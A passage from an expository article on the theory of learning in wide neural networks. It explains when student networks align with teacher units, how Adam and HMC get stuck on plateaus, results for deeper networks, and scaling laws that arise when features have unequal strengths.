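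For ReLU, Adam stalled at about twice the universal error. A single sample from the unaligned state of the posterior would have exactly twice the universal error. Barbier and colleagues concluded that Adam behaves like an approximate sampler of the posterior, as gradient descent seemed to do in quadratic networks with noiseless labels.

For tanh, Adam stalled close to the universal error, so it can't have been sampling the posterior. The error of an unaligned student is the sum of two parts: the teacher's nonlinear part, which the student has not learned, and the student's own nonlinear part, which is unrelated to the teacher's. In a posterior sample, both have variance $g(1)$. An error near $g(1)$ means that the second part is almost absent, so Adam must have found a network that is nearly linear on typical inputs. This network predicts better than a random posterior sample would, but it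 still has not learned anything about the individual units.

The factor of two for a single sample is one case of a general rule. If $V$ is again the variance of a single sample's output given the data, the average of $s$ independent samples varies around the posterior mean with variance $V/s$ instead of $V$. The teacher's share of the error stays at $V$, so the total is

$$\frac Vs+V=\frac{s+1}{s}\,V.$$

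The error is twice the optimal error with one sample, 1.5 times with two, 1.2 times with five and 1.1 times with ten, so most of the improvement comes from the first few samples.

The rule relies on the Nishimori identity, which is exact if the samples come from the whole posterior, but a sampler stuck in the unaligned state explores only part of it. Barbier and colleagues assumed that the rule also holds inside such a metastable state, with the universal error in place of the optimal one. The simulations support this, since the errors of averages over several HMC samples matched the rule both on the plateau and at the end of the run. Barbier and colleagues also measured directly how far the samples deviated from the Nishimori identities, and the deviation vanished on the plateau. The rule does not apply while the sampler is moving from one state to another, and half the error of a single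 sample is then only a rough indicator of the optimal error.

The rule also describes the effect of extra width with Adam. A student five times as wide as the teacher stalled at about 1.2 times the universal error, the value the rule gives for an average of five samples. A plausible explanation is that the wide network contains the equivalent of five teacher-sized networks side by side, with correspondingly smaller readouts, so its output averages them. Extra width would then bring the error closer to the universal value, but not below it without alignment. The only evidence for this explanation is the agreement at one width, so it would be worth checking others.

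Adam does better when the readouts are unequal. In the experiments with $d=150$, Gaussian readouts and large $\alpha$, half of its error was consistently below the universal error, so some units had probably aligned. These results slightly overstate how well Adam does, because Barbier and colleagues stopped each run at its lowest test error, which requires test data.

### How long the escape takes

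The length of the plateau matters more than its existence. If the time to escape grows as a power of $d$, a large network will align if trained long enough, but if it grows exponentially, a large network will never align in practice, however much data it has.

To tell the two apart, Barbier and colleagues trained ReLU students with Adam at $\gamma=0.5$, $\alpha=5$ and $\Delta=10^{-4}$. At $d=200$ this would be 200,000 samples, or ten per inner weight. Aligning greatly reduces the error in this setting, since the optimal error is about 0.00001, roughly a thousandth of the universal error of 0.012. They counted the updates until the test error first fell below a threshold of 0.008, 0.010 or 0.012, using the batch size that reached the threshold fastest for each $d$. They then fitted two curves to the average over ten data sets, one exponential in $d$ and one a power of $d$. The table shows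 the misfit ($\chi^2$) of each curve for the three thresholds in order, with smaller values meaning a better fit.

| Readouts | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 5.6, 9.0, 21.1 | 32.3, 26.5, 61.1 |
| $+1$ or $-1$ at random | 4.5, 6.8, 12.7 | 12.0, 17.4, 16.0 |
| Uniform between $-\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt3$ | 5.1, 1.4, 4.2 | 8.3, 8.6, 3.8 |
| Gaussian | 2.7, 0.8, 3.0 | 0.6, 2.3, 1.4 |

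For equal and random-sign readouts, the exponential fits better at every threshold. For Gaussian readouts, the power law fits better at two of the three thresholds, which is inconclusive. For uniform readouts, which are also continuous, the exponential fits better in most cases.

A similar test with HMC used the mixed activation $\mathrm{He}_2/\sqrt2+\mathrm{He}_3/6$ at $\alpha=1$ and $\Delta=0.1$. Barbier and colleagues followed the overlap $R_2$ between the student's and teacher's quadratic matrices, because half the error of a sample is not reliable during the escape. For equal and random-sign readouts, the exponential again fitted much better than the power law, with a misfit of 1.1 to 2.2 against 6.4 to 8.6. For Gaussian readouts, the two fitted equally well. With discrete readouts, the runs slowed down at the value of $R_2$ that the theory predicts for the unaligned state, but they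 ended about 1% away from the predicted aligned value. This discrepancy is noticeable because the two predicted values differ by only 7 to 9%. Barbier and colleagues do not know whether it is due to the modest size of the networks or to something missing from the theory.

In the Adam tests, the student had the teacher's readouts from the start. When Adam had to learn them as well, it could eventually reach a lower error, but the escape took at least ten times as many updates as the 10,000 to 100,000 needed with fixed, equal readouts. The optimal error is the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from training.

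These measurements cover networks with at most a few hundred inputs and compare only two possible curves. A time that grows as $\exp(\sqrt d)$ would be hard to distinguish from either over this range. The tests also cover only a few general-purpose algorithms, so the failure of Adam and HMC does not show that every fast algorithm must fail. Nobody has proved a lower bound on the running time needed to align units in this model. The claim that a barrier exists also comes from a formula that is unproved for these activations.

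The hardness may still be real. The committee machine with many hidden units has the same kind of gap between what is possible and what known algorithms achieve, and recovering a large matrix with discrete entries from a noisy copy also appears to be hard beyond what can be learned from the eigenvalues. For these reasons, Barbier and colleagues doubt that a fast algorithm can improve on GAMP-RIE when the inner weights are discrete, unless it has strong additional information about the teacher. Their first paper left open whether GAMP-RIE is the best polynomial-time method when $n$ is of order $d^2$, and the question is still unresolved.

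## Two or more hidden layers

Barbier and colleagues applied the same method to deeper networks. With two hidden layers, the network's output is

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{k_2}}\sum_{j=1}^{k_2}v_j\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{k_1}}\sum_{i=1}^{k_1}(W_2)_{ji}\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{w_i\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\right)\right),$$

where the vectors $w_i$ are the rows of the first weight matrix $W_1$. With $d=200$ and 100 units in each hidden layer, $W_1$ has 20,000 weights and $W_2$ has 10,000. The two width ratios are $\gamma_1=k_1/d$ and $\gamma_2=k_2/d$.

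### Products of weight matrices

The linear part of each activation hides simpler networks inside the deep one. If we keep only the linear part of the first activation, what remains is a network with one hidden layer whose inner weights are the product

$$P=\frac{1}{\sqrt{k_1}}W_2W_1.$$

If we keep only the linear part of the second activation, we get a one-hidden-layer network with inner weights $W_1$ and effective readouts

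$$u_i=\frac{1}{\sqrt{k_2}}\sum_{j=1}^{k_2}v_j\,(W_2)_{ji}.$$

A student can learn $P$ without learning $W_1$ or $W_2$. In the example, $P$ has 20,000 entries and its factors have 30,000 in total. The difference of 10,000 arises because multiplying $W_1$ by any invertible $100\times100$ matrix and $W_2$ by its inverse leaves $P$ unchanged. Similarly, a student can learn the quadratic matrix of a shallow network without identifying any hidden unit. The product $P$ therefore needs its own overlap.

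There are only 100 effective readouts, so determining them takes a negligible share of the data, as it does for ordinary readouts. Each is a sum of many random terms, so their distribution is Gaussian even if all the $v_j$ are equal.

A network with $L$ hidden layers has $L(L-1)/2$ products of two or more consecutive weight matrices. Three layers give three products ($W_2W_1$, $W_3W_2$ and $W_3W_2W_1$), and ten layers give 45. A student could learn $W_3W_2W_1$ as a whole, through its separate factors, or by identifying one factor and the product of the other two. The theory would have to track every such combination and find which one the optimal student uses.

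Barbier and colleagues limited this growth by restricting the activation. For two hidden layers they require $\mu_2=0$, because a quadratic part would add more matrices to track. This allows tanh but excludes ReLU. For three or more they also require $\mu_1=0$, which removes all the products and excludes every standard activation. Their example is tanh(2x) with its linear part subtracted and the result rescaled. This function peaks at an input of about 0.5 and turns negative above about 1.4, so it is very different from the activations used in practice. They describe the restrictions as a convenience, because the method would allow more general activations but the formulas would be very long.

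### Three overlaps for two hidden layers

The activation in the two-layer calculations is tanh(2x), rescaled so that its output has variance one. Its linear part then carries $\mu_1^2=0.838$ of the variance and its higher parts $g(1)=0.162$. Barbier and colleagues again assume that the outputs of posterior samples are jointly Gaussian, and they now assume the same for the inputs to the second layer. The covariance between student and teacher is then

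$$K=\mu_1^4+\mu_1^2\,\mathbb{E}_u\!\left[u^2g(Q_1(u))\right]+\mathbb{E}_v\!\left[v^2g\Big(\mu_1^2Q_{21}(v)+\mathbb{E}_u\big[Q_2(v,u)\,g(Q_1(u))\big]\Big)\right].$$

It contains three overlaps:

- $Q_1(u)$ is the overlap of student and teacher for first-layer units with effective readout $u$.
- $Q_2(v,u)$ is the overlap for the second-layer weights that connect first-layer units with effective readout $u$ to second-layer units with readout $v$.
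- $Q_{21}(v)$ is the overlap for the rows of the product $P$ that belong to second-layer units with readout $v$.

The error above the label noise is $1-K$. The table gives its value in four extreme cases.

| What the student has learned | $Q_1$ | $Q_{21}$ | $Q_2$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the linear part | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| The linear part and the product | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| The linear part and the first layer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
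| Everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first row gives the universal error. It is slightly above the 27% that Cui and colleagues' formula gives for two layers with plentiful but still proportional data, only because the rescaled activation sends larger inputs to the second layer.

The product contributes through the function $g$, whose lowest-order term is cubic, so partial knowledge of the product lowers the error very little. With $Q_1=Q_2=0$, an overlap of $Q_{21}=0.5$ lowers the error by less than 0.01, whereas knowing the complete product lowers it by 0.08.

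The second layer cannot specialise before the first, because $Q_2$ appears in the covariance only multiplied by $g(Q_1)$. If $Q_1$ is zero, the labels carry no information about individual second-layer weights, since each of these weights connects to a particular first-layer unit and the student has not yet identified any of those units. The product of the two weight matrices can still have a positive overlap when $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are both zero.

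For equal readouts, the free entropy is the value at a stationary point of

$$\begin{aligned}f=\phi(K)&+\frac{\gamma_1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\psi(\hat Q_1)-\tfrac12Q_1\hat Q_1\right]+\frac{\gamma_1\gamma_2}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\psi(\hat Q_2)-\tfrac12Q_2\hat Q_2\right]\\&+\frac{\gamma_2}{\alpha}\left[\tfrac12\hat Q_{21}(1-Q_{21})+\tilde\iota(\tau)-\tilde\iota(\tau+\hat Q_{21})\right].\end{aligned}$$

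The functions $\phi$ and $\psi$ are the same as for the shallow network. The factors $\gamma_1$, $\gamma_1\gamma_2$ and $\gamma_2$ are the numbers of entries in $W_1$, $W_2$ and $P$, divided by $d^2$. The new function $\tilde\iota(x)$ is the information, per entry, that a noisy observation of strength $x$ gives about the product of two Gaussian matrices. Calculating it is again a matrix denoising problem, but the matrix is rectangular, so the solution uses a rectangular version of the HCIZ integral and singular values instead of eigenvalues.

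As in the shallow case, the derivation replaces the true distribution of the product, given the overlaps of its factors, with a tractable one. The strength $\tau$ is chosen so that the average overlap of the product has its correct value, $\mathbb{E}_u[Q_2(u)Q_1(u)]$. For example, if the student has an overlap of 0.9 with each factor, it already has an overlap of 0.81 with the product, and the data can only increase this.

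Because of this replacement, Barbier and colleagues can neither confirm nor rule out that the two-layer formula is exact. They checked the special case where the first activation is linear and the student is given $W_1$. The network then becomes a shallow one with correlated inputs, and the formula correctly reduces to the one they had derived for that problem. This check does little to test the replacement, because a student given $W_1$ has only one factor left to learn.

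### Which layer the student learns first

Barbier and colleagues tested the two-layer theory with $d=200$, $\gamma_1=\gamma_2=0.5$ and $\Delta=0.2$, for equal and for Gaussian readouts. They drew students from the posterior with HMC, started each run at the teacher's weights and averaged over 20 data sets. The errors and overlaps followed the predicted curves.

The first layer begins to specialise well before the second. The first layer's units have Gaussian effective readouts, so they align one group after another, as in a shallow network with Gaussian readouts. While $Q_2$ and $Q_{21}$ are zero, the formula implies that a small group with effective readout $u$ aligns once $\alpha u^2$ exceeds about 7.3 times the current test error, including label noise. At $\alpha=1$, only the 6% of units with $|u|$ above about 1.9 meet this condition. This gradual start does not depend on the distribution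 of the actual readouts.

The next stage of learning does depend on the readouts. With Gaussian readouts, the student starts to learn the second layer smoothly at $\alpha\approx2.8$, or 112,000 samples for 30,000 inner weights. With equal readouts, it learns the second layer and the product together in a sudden jump, also near 2.8. Just after the jump, the three overlaps are in a different order from the Gaussian case, so "first layer first" is a more reliable description of when learning starts than of how large the overlaps are at every $\alpha$.

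In this model, the order follows simply from the way $Q_2$ depends on $Q_1$. According to Foffano in *How AI Learns*, an article from the authors' institute, Minh-Toan Nguyen finds the order intuitive because deeper layers build more abstract features on the basic ones of earlier layers. But a random teacher has no abstract features, so that explanation doesn't apply here.

The student also learns unevenly within each layer. With equal readouts, the second-layer overlap is the same for every second-layer unit, but it is largest for weights attached to first-layer units with a large $|u|$. With Gaussian readouts, the overlap also varies across second-layer units, and the student first learns the weights that connect strong first-layer units to strong second-layer units. As $\alpha$ grows, the weights attached to weaker units align too.

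Barbier and colleagues mapped this pattern at $\alpha=1.75$, 2.75 and 3.75, averaging over neighbouring weights and over 100 pairs of students and data sets. The maps matched the theory apart from random fluctuations. In the limit, a single student would be enough, because the number of weights in each small patch of the map grows as $d^2$. For the same reason, an overlap with two arguments still counts as a summary.

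Every first-layer unit of a two-layer network eventually aligns, even those with $u$ close to zero, whereas the weakest units of a shallow network with Gaussian readouts do not. A unit with $u$ close to zero adds almost nothing to the part of the output that is linear in the second layer, but it still feeds each second-layer unit. Once the student has learned those connections, it can recover the unit's weights from the nonlinear part of the second activation.

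In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, Nguyen and Barbier (2026) have since extended the formula to readouts of very unequal strength. They found that the optimal error falls as $k_1d/n$ once $n$ is much larger than $k_1d$.

### Three or more hidden layers

Without linear and quadratic parts, the theory needs just one overlap per layer, apart from the last, where the overlap $Q_L(v)$ depends on the readout. The covariance is a nested formula. Starting from $r_0=1$, each layer before the last turns one number into the next, and the last layer averages over the readouts:

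$$r_l=g(r_{l-1}Q_l)\ \text{ for } l<L,\qquad K=\mathbb{E}_v\!\left[v^2\,g\big(r_{L-1}Q_L(v)\big)\right],\qquad g(1)=1.$$

If any overlap is zero, $K$ is zero. A student that has recovered every layer but one predicts no better than one that has learned nothing, so all the layers specialise at the same $\alpha$. Below this $\alpha$, the error equals the variance of the teacher's output.

The nesting makes small errors grow. For the modified tanh, $g(0.9)\approx0.63$, so a network with one hidden layer, equal readouts and an overlap of 0.9 has an error of 37%. With the same overlap in every layer, the error is 87% for two layers and 99.9% for three. Near full recovery, each further layer multiplies the shortfall from 1 by about 4.8.

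For equal readouts and Gaussian weights, the free entropy depends on the overlaps alone:

$$f=\text{constant}-\frac12\ln(\Delta+1-K)+\frac{1}{2\alpha}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\gamma_{l-1}\gamma_l\left[Q_l+\ln(1-Q_l)\right],\qquad\gamma_0=1.$$

The transition is at the smallest $\alpha$ for which some set of positive overlaps gives a value of $f$ as large as all zeros do. Taking every width equal to $d$ makes $\alpha/L$ the number of samples per inner weight, and $\Delta=0.1$ then gives the following:

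| Hidden layers | $\alpha$ at the transition | Samples per weight | Error just above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | about 0.2 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 2.5 | below 0.1 |
| 3 | 9.3 | 3.1 | about 0.05 |

A student needs more data per weight to learn a deeper teacher, and the sudden drop in its error is then larger. At the three-layer transition, all the overlaps jump from zero to more than 0.99, because smaller overlaps would barely reduce the error.

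Barbier and colleagues reached the same conclusion about depth by comparing the error curves of networks with up to three hidden layers at equal $\alpha/L$. The deeper teacher always had the higher optimal error. This could be because the activation had no linear part, so they also compared one and two layers with rescaled tanh, which has one, at $\Delta=0.2$ and with all widths equal to $d$. The two-layer teacher still needed more data per layer, even though its first layer starts to specialise early.

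In calculations for up to five hidden layers, the individual overlaps above the transition always decrease from the first layer to the last, so the student recovers deeper layers less well. The nested formula also accounts for this. An error in the first layer grows as it passes through all the later ones, so the labels constrain the first layer most tightly.

A similar ordering holds between networks of different depths: layer $l+1$ of a network with $L+1$ layers has an overlap no larger than that of layer $l$ in a network with $L$ layers. This is because giving the student the first layer of the deeper network can only improve its estimates of the other layers. For this class of activations, the outputs of the known layer can be treated as uncorrelated Gaussian inputs, so the remaining problem is the same as for the shallower network.

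No matrix integrals appear in this case, and Barbier and colleagues are confident that the formula is exact, although they have not proved it. The theory is therefore most reliable for an activation that nobody uses. The simulations are also small, with nine data sets per point and $d=50$. For two of the three-layer points, Barbier and colleagues had to reduce $d$ to 30 because HMC never left its starting point in larger networks. They sampled posteriors only up to three hidden layers, so no simulation tests the predictions for four and five layers.

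### Training with two hidden layers

A second hidden layer changes where HMC gets stuck when it starts from random weights. Barbier and colleagues ran it on the rescaled tanh network with equal readouts, $\gamma_1=\gamma_2=0.5$, $\alpha=4$ and $\Delta=0.2$. The sampler got below the universal error of 0.30, where it stalls in a shallow network, but got stuck in a different metastable state with an error of 0.20. The measured overlaps showed that the first layer had specialised and the second had not. The theory has a solution with only the first layer specialised and the same error. A perfectly learned first layer would give an error of 0.16, so some of its weaker units were presumably still unaligned.

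Depth helps the sampler in this respect, probably because the effective readouts give the first-layer units unequal strengths even when the actual readouts are equal, so the strongest units can align on their own. The second layer is still a serious obstacle, and HMC went on to reach the fully specialised state only in a small network with $d=50$.

Adam did worse than HMC at the same $\alpha$. For large $d$, it stalled at the universal error, as it does on a shallow tanh network, so it aligned neither layer. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Adam had to learn the readouts while HMC was given them, and in shallow networks learning the readouts greatly slows Adam's escape from the universal error. But Adam's training labels had almost no noise ($\Delta=10^{-4}$), which should have made its task easier. Barbier and colleagues do not know why HMC finds the partly specialised state and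 Adam misses it.

The number of such states is also unclear. The two-layer equations have other solutions, including one where only some first-layer units align, and nobody has systematically worked out which of them are stable enough to trap an algorithm.

A theory of training at extensive width exists so far only for one hidden layer. In *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) studied stochastic gradient descent that uses each sample once. They estimated that the units of a tanh network with equal readouts specialise after on the order of $k^3/\log k$ samples, far more than the order $d^2$ of the interpolation regime. They leave deeper networks to future work. Foffano reports that Barbier's group plans to study next whether practical training algorithms can reach the optimal error.

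## Features of unequal strength and how the error falls with data

In the shallow networks with a general activation analysed so far, the readouts are drawn from a fixed distribution, so most hidden units matter to a similar degree. Nguyen and Barbier studied a teacher in which a few units matter a lot and most matter very little. The optimal error in learning this teacher falls as a power of the number of samples. Engineers measure similar power laws, called scaling laws, when they train language models on more text.

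The teacher has one hidden layer of $k=\gamma d$ units. It is convenient to absorb the factor $1/\sqrt k$ into the readouts, so that the labels are

$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{k}v_i\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{w_i\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\right)+\sqrt\Delta\,\xi,\qquad \sum_i v_i^2=1,\qquad v_i^2\propto i^{-2\beta}.$$

Each unit is a feature, and $v_i$ is its strength. With $\beta=1$ and $k=100$, the strongest feature has 61% of the total squared strength, the second 15% and the tenth 0.6%. If $\beta>1/2$, these shares hardly change as the network gets wider. The teacher's weight vectors are orthogonal, the student is given the readouts, and the activation has no quadratic part ($\mu_2=0$). Since $n$ is much larger than $d$, linear regression recovers the linear part of the teacher almost perfectly, and only the cubic and higher parts, summarised by the function $g$, remain to be learned. For tanh(2x), a student that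 has learned only the linear part has error $g(1)=0.103$.

### Leaving one feature out

Nguyen and Barbier follow one feature at a time and treat the student's uncertainty about the others as noise. The label is the output of feature $i$, plus the sum $R_i$ of the outputs of the other $k-1$ features, plus label noise. The posterior average of $R_i$ depends only on the data, so the student can subtract it from the label. The remaining uncertainty about $R_i$ has variance $\sum_{j \neq i} v_j^2[g(1)-g(q_j)]$, where $q_j$ is the overlap of feature $j$.

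This uncertainty is a sum of many small errors. Nguyen and Barbier assume that it behaves like Gaussian noise, independent from sample to sample. Leaving out one feature hardly changes its variance, which is therefore close to the optimal error $\varepsilon$ above the label noise. The student then faces a network with a single hidden unit, in which the noise has variance $\Delta+\varepsilon$. One signal-to-noise ratio determines how well it can do:

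$$\mathrm{snr}_i=\frac{(n/d)\,v_i^2}{\Delta+\varepsilon}.$$

To solve the single-unit problem, consider just one of the $d$ weights. It has so little influence on the output that the output is nearly linear in it. Each sample is therefore a faint linear measurement of this weight, with a slope that the student knows only as well as it knows the other weights. If the overlap is $q$, the average square of the known slope is $g'(q)$ (times $v_i^2$). The $n$ measurements together amount to one noisy observation of the weight, of strength $\mathrm{snr}_i\,g'(q)$. A Gaussian weight observed with strength $s$ has overlap $s/(1+s)$, so

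$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\mathrm{snr}_i\;g'(q).$$

This equation always has the solution $q=0$, because $g$ starts with a cubic term, and it may have others. The correct solution maximises

$$F(q)=\mathrm{snr}_i\;g(q)+q+\ln(1-q).$$

As with equal readouts, the first term favours alignment, the others oppose it, and a slight alignment always costs more than it gains. A positive overlap wins only when the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds

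$$\lambda=\min_{q}\frac{-q-\ln(1-q)}{g(q)}.$$

For tanh(2x), $\lambda$ is about 19, and the overlap jumps there from zero to about 0.76. The jump depends on the activation. In the single-unit problem, a ReLU unit has no threshold because its linear part reveals the weights from the start, while with activation $|x|$ the overlap grows continuously from zero.

### A staircase of recoveries

Let $m(s)$ be the value of $q$ that maximises $F$ when the signal-to-noise ratio is $s$. The whole network then obeys the fixed-point equations

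$$q_i=m\!\left(\frac{(n/d)\,v_i^2}{\Delta+\varepsilon}\right),\qquad \varepsilon=\sum_{i=1}^{k}v_i^2\left[g(1)-g(q_i)\right].$$

The error determines how accurately the student can estimate each feature, and the error in turn depends on the overlaps. There are $k$ overlaps, but we only need to solve for one number, $\varepsilon$, which a computer can do almost instantly.

Each feature's signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to $v_i^2$, so as the number of samples grows, the features cross the threshold one after another, strongest first. When a feature crosses, its overlap jumps from zero to a large value. Nguyen and Barbier call the number of features above the threshold the effective width, $k_c$.

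The example network has $d=200$, $k=100$, $\beta=1$ and 40,000 samples. Feature $i$ is learnable if $(n/d)\,i^{-2\beta}$ exceeds some constant, so the number of learnable features is $(n/d)^{1/(2\beta)}=\sqrt{200}\approx14$, up to a constant factor that depends on the noise. For tanh(2x), solving the equations gives 21 learnable features if $\Delta=0.01$ and 7 if $\Delta=0.1$.

The features below the threshold act as extra label noise. The optimal error is therefore the same as for a smaller teacher that has only the $k_c$ learnable features and slightly noisier labels. In the example with $\Delta=0.01$, the other 79 features raise the noise variance by only 0.0023. A student does not need to be as wide as the teacher if most of the teacher's features are below the threshold.

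### Two rates of decay

The error has one contribution from the features that the student has learned and one from those it has not. A learned feature contributes

$$v_i^2\left[g(1)-g(q_i)\right]=(\Delta+\varepsilon)\,\frac dn\;\mathrm{snr}_i\left[g(1)-g(q_i)\right].$$

For tanh(2x), the product of $\mathrm{snr}_i$ and the bracket always lies between 1 and about 1.3. A strong feature is easier to learn accurately, but its remaining errors matter more, and the two effects nearly cancel. Each learned feature therefore adds about $(\Delta+\varepsilon)\,d/n$ to the error, roughly the same as fitting $d$ unknowns by linear regression with many samples. A feature the student has not learned adds its whole nonlinear part, $v_i^2g(1)$. In the example, the 21 learned features contribute about 0.0016 and the others 0.0023.

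For $\beta>1/2$, the effective width determines how this error falls with data. While some features are still out of reach, the weakest learnable one sits at the threshold, so $(n/d)\,k_c^{-2\beta}$ is of order one and

$$k_c\sim\left(\frac nd\right)^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

The squared strengths of the features beyond $k_c$ add up to order $k_c^{1-2\beta}$. This equals $k_c\cdot k_c^{-2\beta}$, or about $k_cd/n$, the same order as the contribution of the learned features. Hence

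$$\varepsilon\sim\frac{k_cd}{n}\sim\left(\frac nd\right)^{\frac{1}{2\beta}-1}.$$

For $\beta=1$, the error falls as $n^{-1/2}$, so four times as much data doubles the number of learnable features and halves the error. For $\beta=0.75$, the error falls only as $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as much data. The decay is slower than $1/n$ because the number of weights the student must estimate grows with the data.

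Once $n$ is well above $k^{2\beta}d$, every feature is learnable. The effective width stays at $k$, more data only refine the weights, and the error falls as $kd/n$. In the example, this change happens near $100^2\times200=2$ million samples, or 100 per weight, though this is again only an order-of-magnitude estimate. According to the equations for tanh(2x), the weakest feature becomes learnable at about 650,000 samples for $\Delta=0.01$ and 6.3 million for $\Delta=0.1$.

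In both regimes the error is of order $k_cd/n$, the number of weights worth learning divided by the number of samples. In the interpolation regime, where $n=\alpha d^2$, the strengths of the features therefore decide whether the error stays finite as the network grows:

| Feature strengths | Learnable features | Optimal error |
|---|---|---|
| Similar for all units, above the first transition | order $d$ | constant |
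| Power law, $\beta<1/2$ | order $d$ | constant |
| Power law, $\beta>1/2$ | order $d^{1/(2\beta)}$ | order $d^{1/(2\beta)-1}$ |
| Exponential decay | order $\ln d$ | order $\ln d/d$ |

With $\beta=1$, making the input dimension and the network width four times as large and using sixteen times as much data halves the error, even though the number of samples per weight stays the same. Learning from as many samples as parameters is hard only if the teacher's strength is spread across order $d$ features.

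### How secure the formula is

The derivation is heuristic. It assumes that the leftover uncertainty is Gaussian and independent across samples, which nobody has proved and which could fail if the posterior correlates the errors of different features. It also assumes that each student unit overlaps appreciably with at most one teacher unit. Nguyen and Barbier proved this only for equal strengths, using a symmetry that unequal strengths break. The squares of all $k^2$ overlaps add up to at most about $k$, and by symmetry the off-diagonal ones all have the same average square, so each is of order $1/\sqrt d$ at most.

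When feature strengths are drawn from a fixed distribution and the activation has no quadratic part, the equations agree with the replica formula of Barbier and colleagues. The derivations differ, so the agreement is reassuring.

The simulations test the equations only partly. Nguyen and Barbier sampled the posterior with HMC for tanh(2x), $d=200$, $k=100$ and $\Delta=0.04$, using feature strengths that were similar for all units, followed a power law with $\beta=0.7$, or decayed exponentially. The overlaps of individual features matched the theory closely. But every run started with the first $k_c$ weight vectors equal to the teacher's and the rest random, with $k_c$ taken from the theory. These runs can therefore confirm how accurately the student recovers each learnable feature but, like the earlier runs that started at the teacher, can't confirm where the boundary between learnable and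 unlearnable features lies.

The fixed-point equations can also have several solutions. For the cubic activation $\mathrm{He}_3/\sqrt6$ with equal strengths, $\Delta=0.02$ and 1.07 samples per weight, there are three. The features are then equally easy to learn, and each makes the others easier by reducing the noise, so both "all learned" and "none learned" can be self-consistent. To choose between solutions, Nguyen and Barbier propose maximising

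$$-\frac nd\ln(\Delta+\varepsilon)+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[q_i+\ln(1-q_i)\right],$$

which generalises the free entropy for equal readouts. They call this an educated guess, since the leave-one-out argument cannot produce it. In all their power-law experiments the solution was unique.

The theory does not cover activations with a quadratic part, such as ReLU. Nguyen and Barbier expect the same exponents for these activations, but not the sudden jumps.

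### Earlier results for narrower networks

Defilippis and colleagues had already derived the exponent $\frac{1}{2\beta}-1$ heuristically for quadratic networks in 2025. They pointed out that it matches a 2011 result by Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu on sparse linear regression. In both problems, a learner has to find the few large coefficients among many small ones.

The closest earlier result is a theorem by Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026). In *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models*, they proved both exponents, and a threshold of order $i^{2\beta}d$ samples for feature $i$, for even activations with a quadratic part. They let $d$ grow with a fixed number of features and only then consider many features, so the width ratio $k/d$ is zero. The theorem is about recovering the weight vectors, not the lowest possible test error. They also showed that a fast method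 reaches these rates. It sums the matrices $xx^\top$ over all samples, weighted by a bounded increasing function of the label, and keeps the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are separated from the rest. In a simulation with 2,000 inputs, ten features and $\beta=1$, the error changed from one rate to the other near $n/d=100$, matching the predicted $k^{2\beta}=10^2$.

Two other papers found the staircase in different settings:

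- Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, analysed stochastic gradient descent that uses each noiseless sample once. They proved that the student recovers the features one after another at sharply defined times, with feature $i$ taking a time proportional to $i^{\beta}$. The sum of many such steps is a smooth power law. A student with $k_s$ units eventually levels off at an error of order $k_s^{1-2\beta}$, apart from logarithms.
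- Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery*, studied a layered target whose features are themselves polynomials of degree $q$ in the input. They proved that a layer-by-layer spectral method recovers feature $i$ from about $d^q\,i^{2\beta}$ samples. A standard kernel method needs more than order $d^{2q}$ samples, because it cannot use the layered structure.

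Nguyen and Barbier extend this picture to a width proportional to $d$ and to activations without a quadratic part. They also give the optimal test error with its constants, whereas the earlier theorems give only rates.

### Training with Adam

The optimal error would matter less if ordinary training fell far short of it. Nguyen and Barbier used Adam to train students of various widths on data from a teacher with $d=200$, $k=100$, $\beta=1.2$, $\Delta=0.01$ and the activation tanh(2x), and averaged the results over nine such teachers.

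As with quadratic students, increasing the width $k_s$ of a narrow student reduced the error roughly as $k_s^{1-2\beta}$ (a factor of 2.6 per doubling for $\beta=1.2$), and beyond a certain width the error rose again. While some features could not yet be learned, a student with the theoretical effective width had a lower error than one as wide as the teacher. As the data grew, its error fell with the optimal exponents, first $-7/12$ and then close to $-1$. Girardin and colleagues found the same exponent for the best width of a quadratic student. If $\beta$ is known, an engineer can use the formula for $k_c$ to decide how to widen a model as the dataset grows, without training many models of different sizes.

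At the largest sample sizes, Adam never learned the weakest 5% or so of the features, and the error fell more slowly than $1/n$. The experiments do not show whether this is a limit of the algorithm itself or an effect of the training settings, such as the learning rate.

Adam also did worse when the student's readouts were fixed at the teacher's values. Barbier and colleagues saw the opposite with equal readouts, where learning the readouts made the escape from the plateau at least ten times slower. The unequal strengths probably explain the difference. A student unit with a fixed readout has to find a teacher unit of exactly that strength, whereas a trainable readout can adapt to whichever feature the unit finds.

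To explain why Adam follows the optimal exponents, Nguyen and Barbier conjecture that it learns each feature separately, as the optimal student does, but needs a signal-to-noise ratio higher by a constant factor. This would leave the exponents unchanged.

Two results give reason to doubt that the factor stays constant in larger networks. Zhou and colleagues estimated that one-pass gradient descent with equal readouts needs $k^3/\log k$ samples, whereas the optimal student needs order $kd$, so the ratio grows almost in proportion to the width. Unequal feature strengths can widen the gap. Defilippis and colleagues proved that for most even activations without a quadratic part, message passing needs order $i^{4\beta}d$ samples to find feature $i$, and its error falls with half the optimal exponent, as $n^{-1/4}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$ for $\beta=1$. Neither result covers training a tanh network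 with Adam on reused samples. Still, experiments at a single input dimension, $d=200$, can't show whether training keeps up with the optimum as networks grow.

### Two hidden layers

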